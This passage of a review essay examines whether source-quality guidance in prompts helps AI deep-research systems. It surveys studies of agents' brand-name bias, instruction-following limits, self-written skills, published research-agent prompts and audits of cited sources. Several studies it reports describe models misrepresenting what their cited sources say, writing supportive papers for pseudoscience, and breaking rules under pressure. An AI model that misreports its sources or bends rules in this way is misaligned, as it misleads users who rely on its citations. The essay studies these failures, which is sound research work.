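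Rousseau and colleagues also found that as documents became less trustworthy, the GPT-5 systems and DR-Tulu more often named a particular source in their queries or restricted a search to one website. To a lesser extent, they also added words such as "official" or "reliable source". When the documents were irrelevant, the same systems named sources less often. They seem to have distinguished untrustworthy documents from irrelevant ones and adjusted their queries to address the problem they faced.

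This is the behaviour that source guidance is supposed to produce, and it appeared without any such guidance. The system prompt for the GPT-5 models was a single sentence telling them to search online for information to answer the question. Guidance could plausibly make models that already do this sometimes do it more often. DeepStress doesn't test that, because it varies the documents and keeps the instructions fixed.

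The simulator also made these better queries useless. With trustworthiness set to zero, a search restricted to a government website still returned a page from a fake news site. A real search tool would often have returned a better source, so the 63% of runs that ended without an answer probably overstates how often a cautious agent would get stuck. The simulator also returned only one document at a time, so the agent could not skip a bad result for a better one further down the list. GPT-5-mini is also more than a year old, and was a small model even for its time.

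Guidance in a research brief therefore needs to cover what to do when the system can't find a better source. An instruction to "use only reliable sources" could lead a system to search endlessly or drop an important point. Limiting further searches, then allowing the system to use the weaker source with a clear label, would avoid both problems.

### Trusting a name too much

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) found agents focusing too much on where information comes from, the opposite of the worry discussed so far. Twelve models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, handled 4,822 requests to find products, hotel rooms or academic papers. They searched the real web, received up to ten results per query and chose among them.

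The researchers compared items that met the same requirements, to separate a preference for a source from a preference for its contents. Another model judged whether items matched in this way, using their titles and extracts with source names removed. The researchers also reran each list of results in every rotation, so that each item appeared once in every position. Any remaining difference in how often the agents chose two matched items should mostly reflect the source.

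Every model preferred some sources and avoided others in all three areas, and the models mostly agreed on which ones. All twelve preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, a similar shop. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences.

These preferences could outweigh the request. The researchers paired an item that met a requirement with one that did not, and looked at cases where the agent chose only one of them. When the item that failed the requirement came from a preferred source and the other came from an avoided source, the median agent chose the failing item 68% of the time. It did so 2% of the time when the sources were swapped, and 19% of the time when both sources were neutral.

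Preferring Walmart to an unknown shop can be reasonable, because a buyer may care about delivery and refunds, which the listed requirements leave out. The researchers also swapped the source labels on pairs of items while leaving their text unchanged. GPT-5.6-Luna chose an item more often when it carried a preferred source's name, by 27 percentage points in shopping and 14 points among academic papers. The preference seems harder to justify for papers, since the title and extract are the same under either label.

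The agents' explanations suggest one cause. When a request specified a price and the page didn't give one, agents sometimes said they chose the preferred shop because it was usually cheap. The researchers tried to correct this for five models, using pairs of products, one from a preferred retailer and one from an avoided one. The last three columns show changes in percentage points.

| Model | Chose the preferred retailer | Same price added to both items | Told that the web address says nothing about price | Told that the avoided retailer is usually cheap |
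|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 69% | −4 | −1 | −17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96% | −7 | +1 | −13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | −18 | −1 | −7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96% | −3 | +1 | −23 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 88% | −28 | 0 | −12 |

Telling the models to disregard the source had almost no effect. Telling them something good about the avoided retailer worked on all five, but this is closer to adding an opposite prejudice than to removing the first one. The claim was the same whichever retailer the model avoided, so it was not necessarily true. This method also requires the prompt writer to know in advance which sources the model undervalues. Song and colleagues acknowledge that it counteracts the preference without removing its cause.

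Song and colleagues' neutral instruction failed where Liao and Cao's single sentence about mastheads worked, perhaps because Liao and Cao told the models to judge by the evidence and the models had an article to judge. Song and colleagues ruled out one inference about price and offered nothing to replace it. In three of the five models, supplying the missing price helped less than the favourable claim did, so the retailer's name must have affected the models in some way besides standing in for the price.

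A research system can make the same mistake when a respected publisher's page covers the topic but not the exact claim. It may assume the page supports the claim, or choose it over a specialist's page that answers the question directly. Guidance to "prefer reputable publishers" would reinforce this bias. It would be safer to check first whether each page contains evidence for the claim, and then use reputation to choose among those that do.

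### What fuller instructions do for a report

Unlike these experiments, *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* measured the quality of full reports, and it tested the effect of removing information from the user's request. The researchers took detailed questions from three benchmarks and wrote versions that left out the scope (such as a period or a group of patients), the technical terms, the user's preferences about the answer, or all three. Two specialised research models and GPT-5.4 with search tools then wrote reports, which another model scored against the needs expressed in the original question.

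Removing everything lowered the average score by 26% to 65%, depending on the system and the benchmark. Part of this drop comes from the method itself. One question was about using the drug tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, the report drifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The report may have been a good answer to the question it received, but users who leave out such details would still get the wrong report.

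The systems seldom asked what the user meant. When given the vaguest questions, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, and the two specialised models did so in at most 2%. This supports the clarifying questions, a part of Lawsen's set-up that has nothing to do with sources.

The fall in scores also shows how much of a brief's benefit could come from scope and terminology alone. Clearer requests produced more relevant reports, but the share of cited documents that supported the claims they were cited for didn't change significantly in any version. For GPT-5.4, it was 71% with the full question and 69% with the vaguest one.

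The preferences are the closest thing in this study to source guidance, because they include criteria for the answer as well as its format. Removing them usually affected the score less than removing the scope or technical terms, and often had no significant effect. It also didn't significantly change how many of the words in the search queries came from the user's request. Removing the scope or technical terms did, and the systems replaced the missing words with their own. Perhaps systems use instructions about the subject in their queries more readily than instructions about how to do the work. The test wasn't designed to show this, though, and far fewer questions had preferences to remove than had scope or terms.

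A prompt can also make a system less critical. *PseudoBench* (2026) gave research systems pseudoscientific ideas and scored the full-length papers they wrote. The original prompt emphasised working autonomously and supporting the idea. On 200 of the tasks, the researchers instead gave OpenAI's agent Codex a neutral prompt with no advice on sources. The papers' agreement with the pseudoscience fell by 35% and their persuasiveness by 55%, with no loss of general quality, but Codex still wrote a supportive paper for 51.5% of the ideas. A user who asks for "the case for" something may therefore undo much of what a paragraph on source quality could achieve.

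*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) contains an instruction for deep research systems, which may retrieve misleading documents that nobody can identify in advance. The researchers add it unchanged to every query before the research starts. The instruction focuses on claims that affect the conclusion. The system may treat such a claim as fact only if a primary or directly relevant source supports it, or if several reliable sources do and they don't appear to repeat one another. Otherwise, it should qualify the claim, mark it as uncertain or leave it out.

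This wording addresses several failures from the earlier experiments. It covers the case where the only available source is a bad one, which the SMeL Test's warning left vague, and it tells the system not to count copies of a claim as confirmation. It also gives the system options other than silence, so the system has less reason to keep searching forever. It names no trusted domains, so it can go into any brief, but the system has to recognise reliable sources for itself.

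### Building source checks into the search

A prompt only asks the model to remember its guidance. The software around the model can instead apply a source check after every search. Zhao, Long and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTrace*, built a research system that does this, using a checklist from library teaching called the CRAAP test (currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose). One model reads each page and gives it separate scores from 1 to 5 for relevance and credibility. The combination determines the next step:

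- If the pages are relevant and credible, the system looks for more from the same kind of source.
- If they are relevant but not credible, it checks their claims against authoritative sources.
- If it can't open a page, because of a paywall for example, it tries another type of source.
- If the pages are irrelevant, it follows up anything unexpected they contained or broadens the search.

The second rule makes the system search again when it doubts a source. In the SMeL Test, Gemini expressed doubt about a piece of fan fiction but used it anyway. A rule like this would at least have made it look for confirmation. However, a language model still assigns the scores, so the check is limited by how well that model can judge an unfamiliar page.

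Zhao and colleagues tested the system on 100 research questions and then removed this feedback. The average score of its reports fell by about two points from 52.6, the number of searches rose by 22%, and 14 of the 100 questions ran past the 90-minute limit. This clear loss can't be attributed specifically to removing the credibility scores, because the same change also removed the relevance scores, the signals for blocked pages and unexpected findings, and the rules for choosing the next step. Removing only the relevance scores might well have led the system to waste as many searches.

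The outcome measure is also a problem. The benchmark's judge scores reports on comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well they follow the request, so a system could replace every blog it cites with the primary document behind it without raising any of these scores. To measure what the credibility scores contribute, researchers would have to remove only those from the system and have people rate the sources in the finished reports.

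## Evidence from other tasks on stating, applying and writing guidance

Language models also fail to act on what they know in tasks unrelated to sources, so the recognition-use gap probably has some general causes. The evidence on guidance that models write for themselves is less encouraging for Lawsen's model-written briefs. On practical tasks such as data analysis, this guidance has usually helped less than guidance from people, and in several tests it lowered the success rate.

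### Stating a rule and applying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were asked to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. They also had to say whether given examples fitted each concept, produce their own examples, and edit examples to make them fit or not fit. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then seemed to recognise that they didn't.

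The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still got 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. They misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples, which the paper reports as 55% because it doubles the error rate to account for guessing, which would be right half the time.

The classification errors matter most for source guidance. A model may correctly state the rule "prefer primary sources" and then misjudge which of two pages is the primary one. Putting the rule in the prompt would not correct that, because the model can already state it.

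To address the objection that reciting a definition is a low bar, Mancoridis and colleagues also required several correct classifications before they counted a concept as understood. Performance on further examples improved only modestly. The tasks might also be hard for people. In response, the researchers give examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, rather than human scores.

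They also had models create an example and judge it in a separate conversation. On an inconsistency scale from 0 (fully consistent) to 1 (no better than chance), GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. Yet DeepSeek-R1 got 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks wrong, so a model can judge its own examples consistently and still misapply a concept. All of these models are old, and there doesn't appear to be a published rerun on current ones.

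### Reaching the right conclusion and acting on it

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used a game with several buttons, each of which pays a random reward around its own unknown average. A good player has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that may be better. A standard method gives each button the score

average reward so far + a bonus that shrinks the more often the button has been pressed,

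and presses the button with the highest score. The researchers told Google's Gemma 2 27B to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them.

The model identified the right button in 87% of cases. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, though the paper's introduction gives this figure as 64%. The model had a correct procedure and had done the calculation, but it usually didn't act on the result.

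This result comes from one fairly small 2024 model playing games of only 50 rounds. Schmied and colleagues expect larger models to behave similarly but did not test any. The failure was also specific, since the model mainly avoided buttons it hadn't tried. Making the model try every button at the start worked best of the remedies they compared, and brought it close to the standard method's results. Research systems face a similar choice between relying on the pages they have found and looking for better ones, so requiring them to search for the primary document might also help.

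*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested four newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5. Each managed the stock of a simulated electronics importer for 26 weeks and could detect problems such as port congestion or a failing supplier only from noisy signs. The models had to explain every order in writing, and another model checked whether the explanation named the problem. Each model named 84% to 88% of the problems, typically within a week.

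Their results differed much more. A score of 0 matches a fixed restocking rule that ignores all warning signs, and a score of 1 matches a statistical method given the same signs. GPT-5.4 scored 0.62, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49, Grok scored −0.13 and DeepSeek scored −0.23. The two models with negative scores were the quickest to name the problems. In one run, Claude's shelves were empty, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were on their way, even though it had diagnosed the port congestion that was delaying them. DeepSeek instead overreacted to a two-week canal closure, buying so much protection that the costs continued after the canal reopened.

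This is weaker evidence of a gap than the button game, because knowing that a port is blocked doesn't tell you how much to order. The models may just have been bad at planning stock. Deb and Krishnan also report that during long disruptions, 34% to 43% of correctly diagnosed weeks ended in a shortage, but they note that the worst weeks are also the easiest to diagnose. Their prompt gave no advice on strategy, and they didn't test whether adding it would help.

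In other settings the gap is small. The three models in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) committed strongly to following the rules in every run, and broke them under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) measured how often models had the relevant medical knowledge about a cancer case but did not commit to a decision. The rate ranged from 3.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 9.1% for Qwen 3.6-Plus. Gemini committed more readily in general and was often wrong, so its low rate was not a sign of better judgement. A research system that always picks a source could likewise look decisive without choosing well.

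### Procedures written by people and by models

*SkillsBench* tests whether agents do better with written procedures, called skills. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference documents, which the agent can open when it needs them. The benchmark has 87 practical tasks, such as finding flood-risk stations in river data, and checks the results automatically.

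In the first condition, the agent receives only the task. In the second, it also receives skills that people selected and checked. These skills cover that class of problem but don't give the answer. In the third, an agent reads the task, looks around the working environment and writes its own skills using Anthropic's official guide to skill writing. A fresh session then attempts the task with those skills.

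Human-curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent software, and every combination improved. The researchers tested self-written skills on three of them:

| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written | Human-curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

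Self-written guidance did badly here, but much of the problem may lie in how the agents received it. In 10 of 12 runs that the researchers examined for Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. That would explain why the skills didn't help, but not why the pass rate fell by 11 points. Missing runs can account for at most about three of those points. With Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes used up the run before the agent produced an answer. Neither problem applies to a brief that a user pastes into the prompt.

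Some skills did contain harmful mistakes. One included the confident claim that a 3D scan used millimetres, and the agent that followed it calculated a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The human-curated skill warned against assuming millimetres. This example is debatable, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the check to also accept the answer based on millimetres. The clearest success for self-written skills is equally debatable as evidence, because that skill listed the exact items the check would look for.

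The size of the loss also depends on the version of the benchmark. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites an earlier version in which self-written skills lowered the pass rate by only 1.3 points on average.

On coding tasks, the difference between human-written and model-written guidance nearly disappears. Many programmers keep a file of instructions for agents in their project. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that model-written files slightly reduced the success rate and developer-written ones slightly increased it, but neither effect was statistically significant. The agents generally followed the instructions, ran more tests and explored more widely, which cost more without clearly improving the results. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no benefit and attributed the failures to a lack of programming skill rather than missing knowledge about the project.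 Guidance on judging sources could similarly lead a model to search more and write more careful-looking notes without producing a better report.

### What models leave out

*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an expert's advice a model would come up with by itself. Each of six models wrote ten skills from a one-sentence description of the topic. For each model, GPT-5.6-Luna, one of the six, then checked whether each paragraph, list entry or other item in the expert's skill appeared in any of the ten.

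GPT-5.6-Luna judged its own skills and found that 42% of the items in the *SkillsBench* skills appeared in none of its ten. GPT-6.1-Sol rechecked 20 of the tasks and agreed with about 90% of these judgements. When GPT-5.6-Luna wrote 30 more skills on each topic, the missing items appeared in only 1.1% of them on average, so the omissions were not due to chance. Different models also left out many of the same items. On average, 82% of the items missing from one model's skills were also missing from another's, compared with the 48% expected if the omissions were unrelated. Asking a second model to add to the first one's guidance may therefore not help much.

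The items missing from the models' own skills were valuable. The researchers had the models rewrite the expert skills 30 times, telling them each time to find problems and improve the text but giving them no feedback on how well it worked. The average pass rate fell from 40.2% to 25.7%. The rewrites kept 83% of the items that a model always included in its own skills, but only 19% of those it never included. Restoring the lost items that the model never included recovered 8.8 percentage points, while restoring all the other lost items recovered 4.4.

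Thirty rewrites is extreme, but the first one alone lowered scores by 7.1 points on average. Lawsen's set-up includes one such rewrite, because Claude turns the reference files into a brief. If those files contain an unusual but useful rule, Claude may well replace it with a more conventional one. A user who has written good source guidance should probably have it copied into the brief word for word.

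The same study offers some indirect support for reminders. The researchers left the expert's text unchanged, marked the items that the model would not have written itself, and added a note asking the agent to carry them into its plan. The pass rate rose by an average of 4.8 points, although the marks added no new advice. The gain was 12.6 points for GPT-5.6-Luna but only 1.1 to 5.7 for the other five models. With 87 tasks, 1.1 points is one task, so some of these gains could be chance. A comparison with randomly marked items would show whether it matters which items are marked.

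### Guidance that improves with feedback

Self-written procedures work better when the model can revise them. In *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), agents without skills passed 16.9% of the tasks, and agents with skills written in one attempt passed 11.5%. When the model revised its skills using a teacher's feedback on batches of tasks, the pass rate rose to 22.1%. When it used its own feedback, the pass rate was 12.8% if it reviewed one task at a time and 16.2% if it reviewed several together.

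Repeated refinement can beat human-written procedures. *Skill∞* (2026), which starts from a generic skill and optimises it automatically, reached 60.7% on *SkillsBench*, compared with 56.4% for human-curated skills, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for plain self-written ones. *SkillsBench* scores from different papers aren't directly comparable because the tasks have changed between versions (*Evolve Where It Matters*, 2026). On a different benchmark, *MUSE-Autoskill* found that self-created skills did better than no skills but worse than human-written ones.

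A user who asks for one brief and runs it once is like the agents that got only one attempt. Feedback is also harder to get on source quality than on a task with an automatic check, since someone has to open the citations and judge them. A guide that a person reuses across many reports can still improve from feedback. Caulfield similarly checked his prompt's output line by line, and such corrections may well matter more to a prompt's value than who wrote the first draft.

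### Why self-written source guidance could still help

None of these studies had a model write its own source-evaluation guidance and then use it for research, so they don't settle whether Lawsen is right. There are reasons to expect self-written guidance to work better here than in *SkillsBench*. Many *SkillsBench* tasks depend on specialised procedures, and human-curated skills helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and least in mathematics (9.7 points). The researchers suggest that skills add less where training already covers the subject well. Basic advice on judging sources is very common in training data, so a model's own version should have fewer gaps.

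Even if such guidance adds no knowledge, it could remind a model of a rule when the model makes a decision, as the short rule in Zhang and colleagues' experiment seems to have done. It could also turn a vague principle into a specific step, such as finding the original report before citing a figure.

The guidance could also fail because it is too generic. It will probably recommend preferring official publications and checking dates, but it may not include details a specialist would add, such as that the authoritative figure for the alternative meat market comes from the Good Food Institute. It may also leave out faults the model doesn't detect in its own work, such as giving a respected name too much weight. Giving the model examples of its own bad citations before it writes the guidance might help with this.

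To find out what is missing with little effort, researchers could ask a model for ten source guides and check which rules in Caulfield's published prompt appear in none of them. That would show which rules a person has to supply, but not whether those rules improve reports.

### How many instructions a model can follow

Adding everything a specialist might say creates another problem, because models follow a smaller share of instructions as the number grows. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) reanalysed reports from IFScale, a 2025 benchmark in which models write a business report containing a list of required words. All 24 model configurations included 92% to 100% of the words when given 10, but only 7% to 69% when given 500.

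Few briefs contain close to 500 instructions, but compliance can fall with far fewer. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that nearly all models complied distinctly less once a prompt contained more than 15 constraints. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini rules for replacing one word with another in a meaningless text, so that every rule was equally simple. The model could follow 37 or 38 rules with 95% of the replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

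If a model follows each rule 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it follows all *n* rules with probability 0.95^*n*, which is 60% for 10 rules and 21% for 30. A page-long brief could easily contain 30 instructions once it covers scope, format and style as well as sources. One broken rule rarely ruins a report, but breaking the rule about sources defeats the main purpose of the guidance.

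These figures may understate how well current systems perform, since most come from models released in 2025 or earlier. But they may overstate how well models follow guidance on sources, because including a given word takes no judgement. *AGENTIF* (2025), which uses instructions from real agent applications, also found that performance generally declined as instructions became longer or contained more constraints. It recommends splitting a task into parts with shorter instructions.

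*SkillsBench* also found that the longest human-curated skills helped least. Tasks gained 19.0 points with compact instructions, 21.5 with standard-length ones, 14.5 with detailed ones and 0.7 with the longest. Only five tasks were in the last group, and they may have been harder to improve for other reasons. Still, a user whose brief already has many rules should probably cut the style advice before adding another rule about sources.

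Models also lose track of instructions as a conversation gets longer. Kutomanov's review of earlier work describes a test in which models answered questions about images while requirements for their answers accumulated over 20 turns. Average compliance fell from 81% to 64%. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 percentage points. Much of the difficulty was therefore in retrieving the requirements from earlier in the conversation. This supports repeating the source rules when a deep research system starts to write, and perhaps before it chooses which pages to open.

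## Reports from builders and audits of deployed systems

Some builders of deep research systems have put source-evaluation guidance into their prompts. Anthropic gave the most favourable account of the results in June 2025, when it described the system behind Claude's Research feature. Human testers noticed that early versions consistently chose content farms, which mass-produce pages to rank well in search engines, over authoritative sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic reports that adding rules about source quality to the prompts "helped resolve this issue".

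The wording suggests that the better pages were in the search results, but further down. If so, the agents could reach good sources but weren't using them, and this is where guidance could help most.

But Anthropic covers the episode in two sentences. It doesn't give the share of content farms before or after the change, or compare versions that differed only in the source rules. It was also changing other instructions. For example, it told the agents to start with short, broad queries because they tended to write long, specific ones that returned few results, and this instruction alone could have led them to better pages. Lawsen's account of his briefs has the same gaps.

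Anthropic had a way to measure the change, because its automated grader already scored reports for source quality, but it hasn't published the scores. Anthropic also recommends starting with about 20 test queries, because an early change to a prompt might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%. On 20 queries, that is a rise from 6 successes to 16, which is hard to miss. A rise from 30% to 40% would be only 2 more successes, which could easily be chance. If the testers used samples this small, they could have been confident only of a large effect.

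The testers did at least look at the sources. Someone who reads only the finished reports can easily assume that a change in the prompt also changed the sources. In Sharma and Suchdev's experiment, 21 of the 24 reports whose prompts asked for attention to growth or resilience took on that focus, but there was no detectable change in the sources returned or cited.

### What Anthropic's prompts ask for

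As Simon Willison pointed out at the time, Anthropic also added example prompts from the system to its public cookbook. The prompt for the subagents, which do the searching, is available in a copy titled *research subagent zh*. Its guidance on sources takes up about one paragraph, most of it a list of warning signs:

- news aggregators instead of the original source
- false authority, or passive wording with unnamed sources
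- general qualifiers without specifics, and unconfirmed reports
- marketing language and spin
- speculation, and misleading or cherry-picked data

The prompt emphasizes that if a page contains a financial projection or a claim that something "could" happen, the subagent must report it as a prediction, not as an event. The subagent must also open the most promising pages instead of relying on search extracts, and flag any doubts to the lead agent.

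Having subagents flag their doubts is a sensible addition because it puts a warning in front of the model that writes the report, although that model can still ignore it. In the SMeL Test, Gemini identified a source as fan fiction but lost the warning before it finished writing. Nothing later in the process would restore a lost warning. According to *anthropic cookbook research agent prompts*, a third-party summary, the citation agent may only add citations, and its output fails a check if any of the text has changed.

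According to the same summary, the lead agent must include source-quality guidelines in every task it gives a subagent. This addresses the worry that guidance given to the lead agent won't reach the subagents. Subagents therefore get both a fixed paragraph of guidance in their prompt and guidelines that the lead agent writes for each task. The task-specific guidelines are close to what Lawsen proposed, but Anthropic hasn't published separate results for them.

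The main omission is lateral reading. Every warning sign on the list is visible on the page, and no rule tells the subagent to look up who publishes an unfamiliar site, so a soberly written marketing blog might pass. The budget would discourage such lookups anyway. A subagent should normally make five to ten tool calls, and the system terminates it if it exceeds 20, so looking up four or five publishers could use half of a normal budget.

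The prompt also forbids the subagent from using a tool called "evaluate_source_quality", because it is broken. The name suggests that Anthropic had at least considered using a separate tool to rate sources, but the prompt doesn't explain what the tool did.

Anthropic also reports that its Claude 4 models were good at improving a prompt when given both the prompt and an example of how it failed. In one case, an agent tried out a badly described tool dozens of times and rewrote the description, and later agents finished their tasks in 40% less time. Although this case involved tools rather than sources, it fits the finding from *EvoHarnessBench* that self-written instructions improve with feedback.

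### Rules in other published prompts

Two other prompts contain similar rules. Tessl's *research agent* lists a prompt from the software company Mastra that ranks primary sources first, then reputable secondary sources, specialist blogs and forums. The prompt requires the agent to point out conflicts between sources instead of silently choosing one side. 21st.dev's *Deep researcher*, a template for Claude Sonnet 4.6, tells the model to prefer primary sources, official documents and peer-reviewed work to blog posts and aggregators, and to end with a section on confidence and gaps.

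These prompts show that builders think the rules are worth including, but neither prompt appears to have a published test. The rules also don't fully fit Anthropic's experience. Its testers counted personal blogs among the good sources that agents had wrongly passed over, and an agent told to prefer peer-reviewed work to blog posts could make the same mistake. The Icelandic service's test of its list of trusted domains is still a rare case of a builder publishing results with and without the guidance.

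### How credible the sources are

Audits measure what deployed systems cite. For *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) took 100 claims from fact-checking articles, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They put each claim to four assistants through the ordinary web interfaces, using six wordings. Three presented the user as a fact-checker who wanted to verify the claim, and three as someone who already believed it and wanted confirmation.

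The researchers rated the cited sites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check's scores and left out sites without a rating.

| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible, user as fact-checker | Non-credible, user as believer | Sources per chat | Chats citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 20 | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 6 | 3.5% |
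| Qwen Chat | 80% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |

Non-credible sources were rare, but the assistants cited so many sources that about one in seven chats with the OpenAI models included a disinformation site. GPT-4o did worst on the war in Ukraine, where 4.6% of its sources were non-credible. The four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources on that topic, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets.

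The user's attitude made little difference. GPT-4o's results changed the most, but even their 95% confidence intervals overlap. This is the only part of the audit that varies the prompt, and it suggests that a sceptical user doesn't automatically get better sources. It doesn't test guidance, though, because saying that you want to verify a claim doesn't explain how to choose sources.

When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, 86% of its sources were credible, compared with 70% when it didn't. But it reasoned in only 58 of 600 chats, and the system chose when, so good sources may have been easier to find in those chats. *Verified Misguidance* compared two pairs of models from the same provider, with one model in each pair using reasoning and the other not. The share of unsuitable sources differed by at most about two percentage points, which makes it less likely that reasoning explains all of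 GPT-5's improvement.

The audit probably makes the assistants look better than they would in ordinary research. Fact-checkers had already written about every claim, and fact-checking sites supplied between 16% and 35% of the citations. A search for the size of a market would find no such articles. The audit also left out unrated sites, which include most of the company blogs and small sites that people complain about in research reports. The data come from the second half of 2025, so newer versions may behave differently.

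### Pages that a machine probably wrote

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, looked at a different sign of quality. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected 26,266 different cited pages. They could extract text from 19,154 of these, and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. Pangram classed 3,056 pages, or 16%, as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. The share ranged from 7% for ChatGPT to 28% for Copilot. (ChatGPT's figure seems to count pages that the detector never saw as human-written, so it is probably too low.)

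The uncertainty comes mostly from pages that the detector missed. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written and 200 AI-generated texts prepared for the test. The researchers then tried 105 articles from seven news sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. It missed 31% of them, assuming that all of them really were AI-generated. If it missed the same share of the cited pages and raised no false alarms, the true figure would be

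0.16 / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.23,

or 23%. The real miss rate may be lower, since some of the 105 articles could have had human authors. False alarms are also possible. All the human-written test texts date from before 2022, and people's writing may have changed since then.

AI-generated pages aren't necessarily bad sources. Pangram also flagged pages on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers, and on a United Nations climate site. But one of the sites with the most flagged pages describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool" and says "Accuracy is hard".

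The more useful finding for source guidance is that the AI-generated pages were spread over a huge number of sites. The 25 most-cited sites accounted for only 3% of these pages, and 59% of all cited sites appeared only once. A list of trusted or banned domains would miss most of these sites, and a model is unlikely to know their reputations. A rule to look for a disclosure of AI use wouldn't help either, because the researchers checked 200 flagged pages by hand and found no disclosure on any of them.

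### A suitable source and a supported claim

A citation can fail because the source is poor or because the source doesn't support the claim, and source guidance mainly addresses the first problem. *Verified Misguidance* measured both. In the spring of 2026, its researchers put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to ten models from five providers. The models received a neutral prompt that expressed no preference about sources. Another model then judged each citation on three points:

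- *Purpose*: whether the source's purpose fits the question. A promotional page cited for a factual question fails.
- *Suitability*: whether this type of source is credible enough for the subject. A forum is fine for programming but not for medicine.
- *Fidelity*: whether the answer reflects what the source says.

Citations failed the purpose criterion 5.1% of the time, suitability 27.1% and fidelity 30.6%. The low figure for purpose is surprising because 21% of the citations were to companies. The researchers attribute it to the large number of pages meant to inform, but a marketing blog written as a helpful guide could easily be mistaken for one.

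In areas such as health, law and finance, where suitable sources matter most, 38% of citations came from unsuitable sources, compared with 21% elsewhere. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs.

The models that chose better sources tended to represent them less faithfully. The last column of the table assumes that the two kinds of failure are independent within each row, as they roughly were across the whole dataset.

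| Model | Unsuitable source | Distorted source | Citations with neither fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 42% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku | 30% | 12% | 61% |
| All ten models | 27% | 31% | 51% |

If guidance reduced Claude Haiku's use of unsuitable sources to GPT-5's level and changed nothing else, the share of its citations with neither fault would rise from 61% to about 81%. The gain might be smaller in practice, because official documents may be harder to summarise accurately than blog posts. Even perfect choice of sources would raise GPT-5's share only from 53% to 58%, and GPT-5 would gain far more from reading its sources carefully.

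*Cited but Not Verified* measured how often cited pages supported the claims in longer reports. The researchers built their own research agent and ran it with 14 models on questions from a set of 130. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the specific facts. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. But the share of claims that the pages supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

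The scoring was fairly strict. A citation counted for all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, and a claim failed if the judging model was uncertain. Vykopal and colleagues, who accepted support from any source cited in an answer, found support for 74% to 86% of claims.

Support fell as the models searched more, steeply for one of the two tested. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 79% with two tool calls to 46% with ten and 17% with 150, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. Guidance that makes a system look up every publisher might therefore reduce support. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, but reports based on more searching may also contain more claims, and more specific ones, that are harder to support.

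None of these three checks measures source quality, and the checks in commercial products can miss it too. Nimbleway, which sells research agents, includes a sample brief on a company in its documentation. The brief takes a funding figure from a funding-tracker page, and the accompanying trust report grades the claim "high" because it has a citation. Nimbleway does warn readers that the figure is "a lead to check, not a verified fact".

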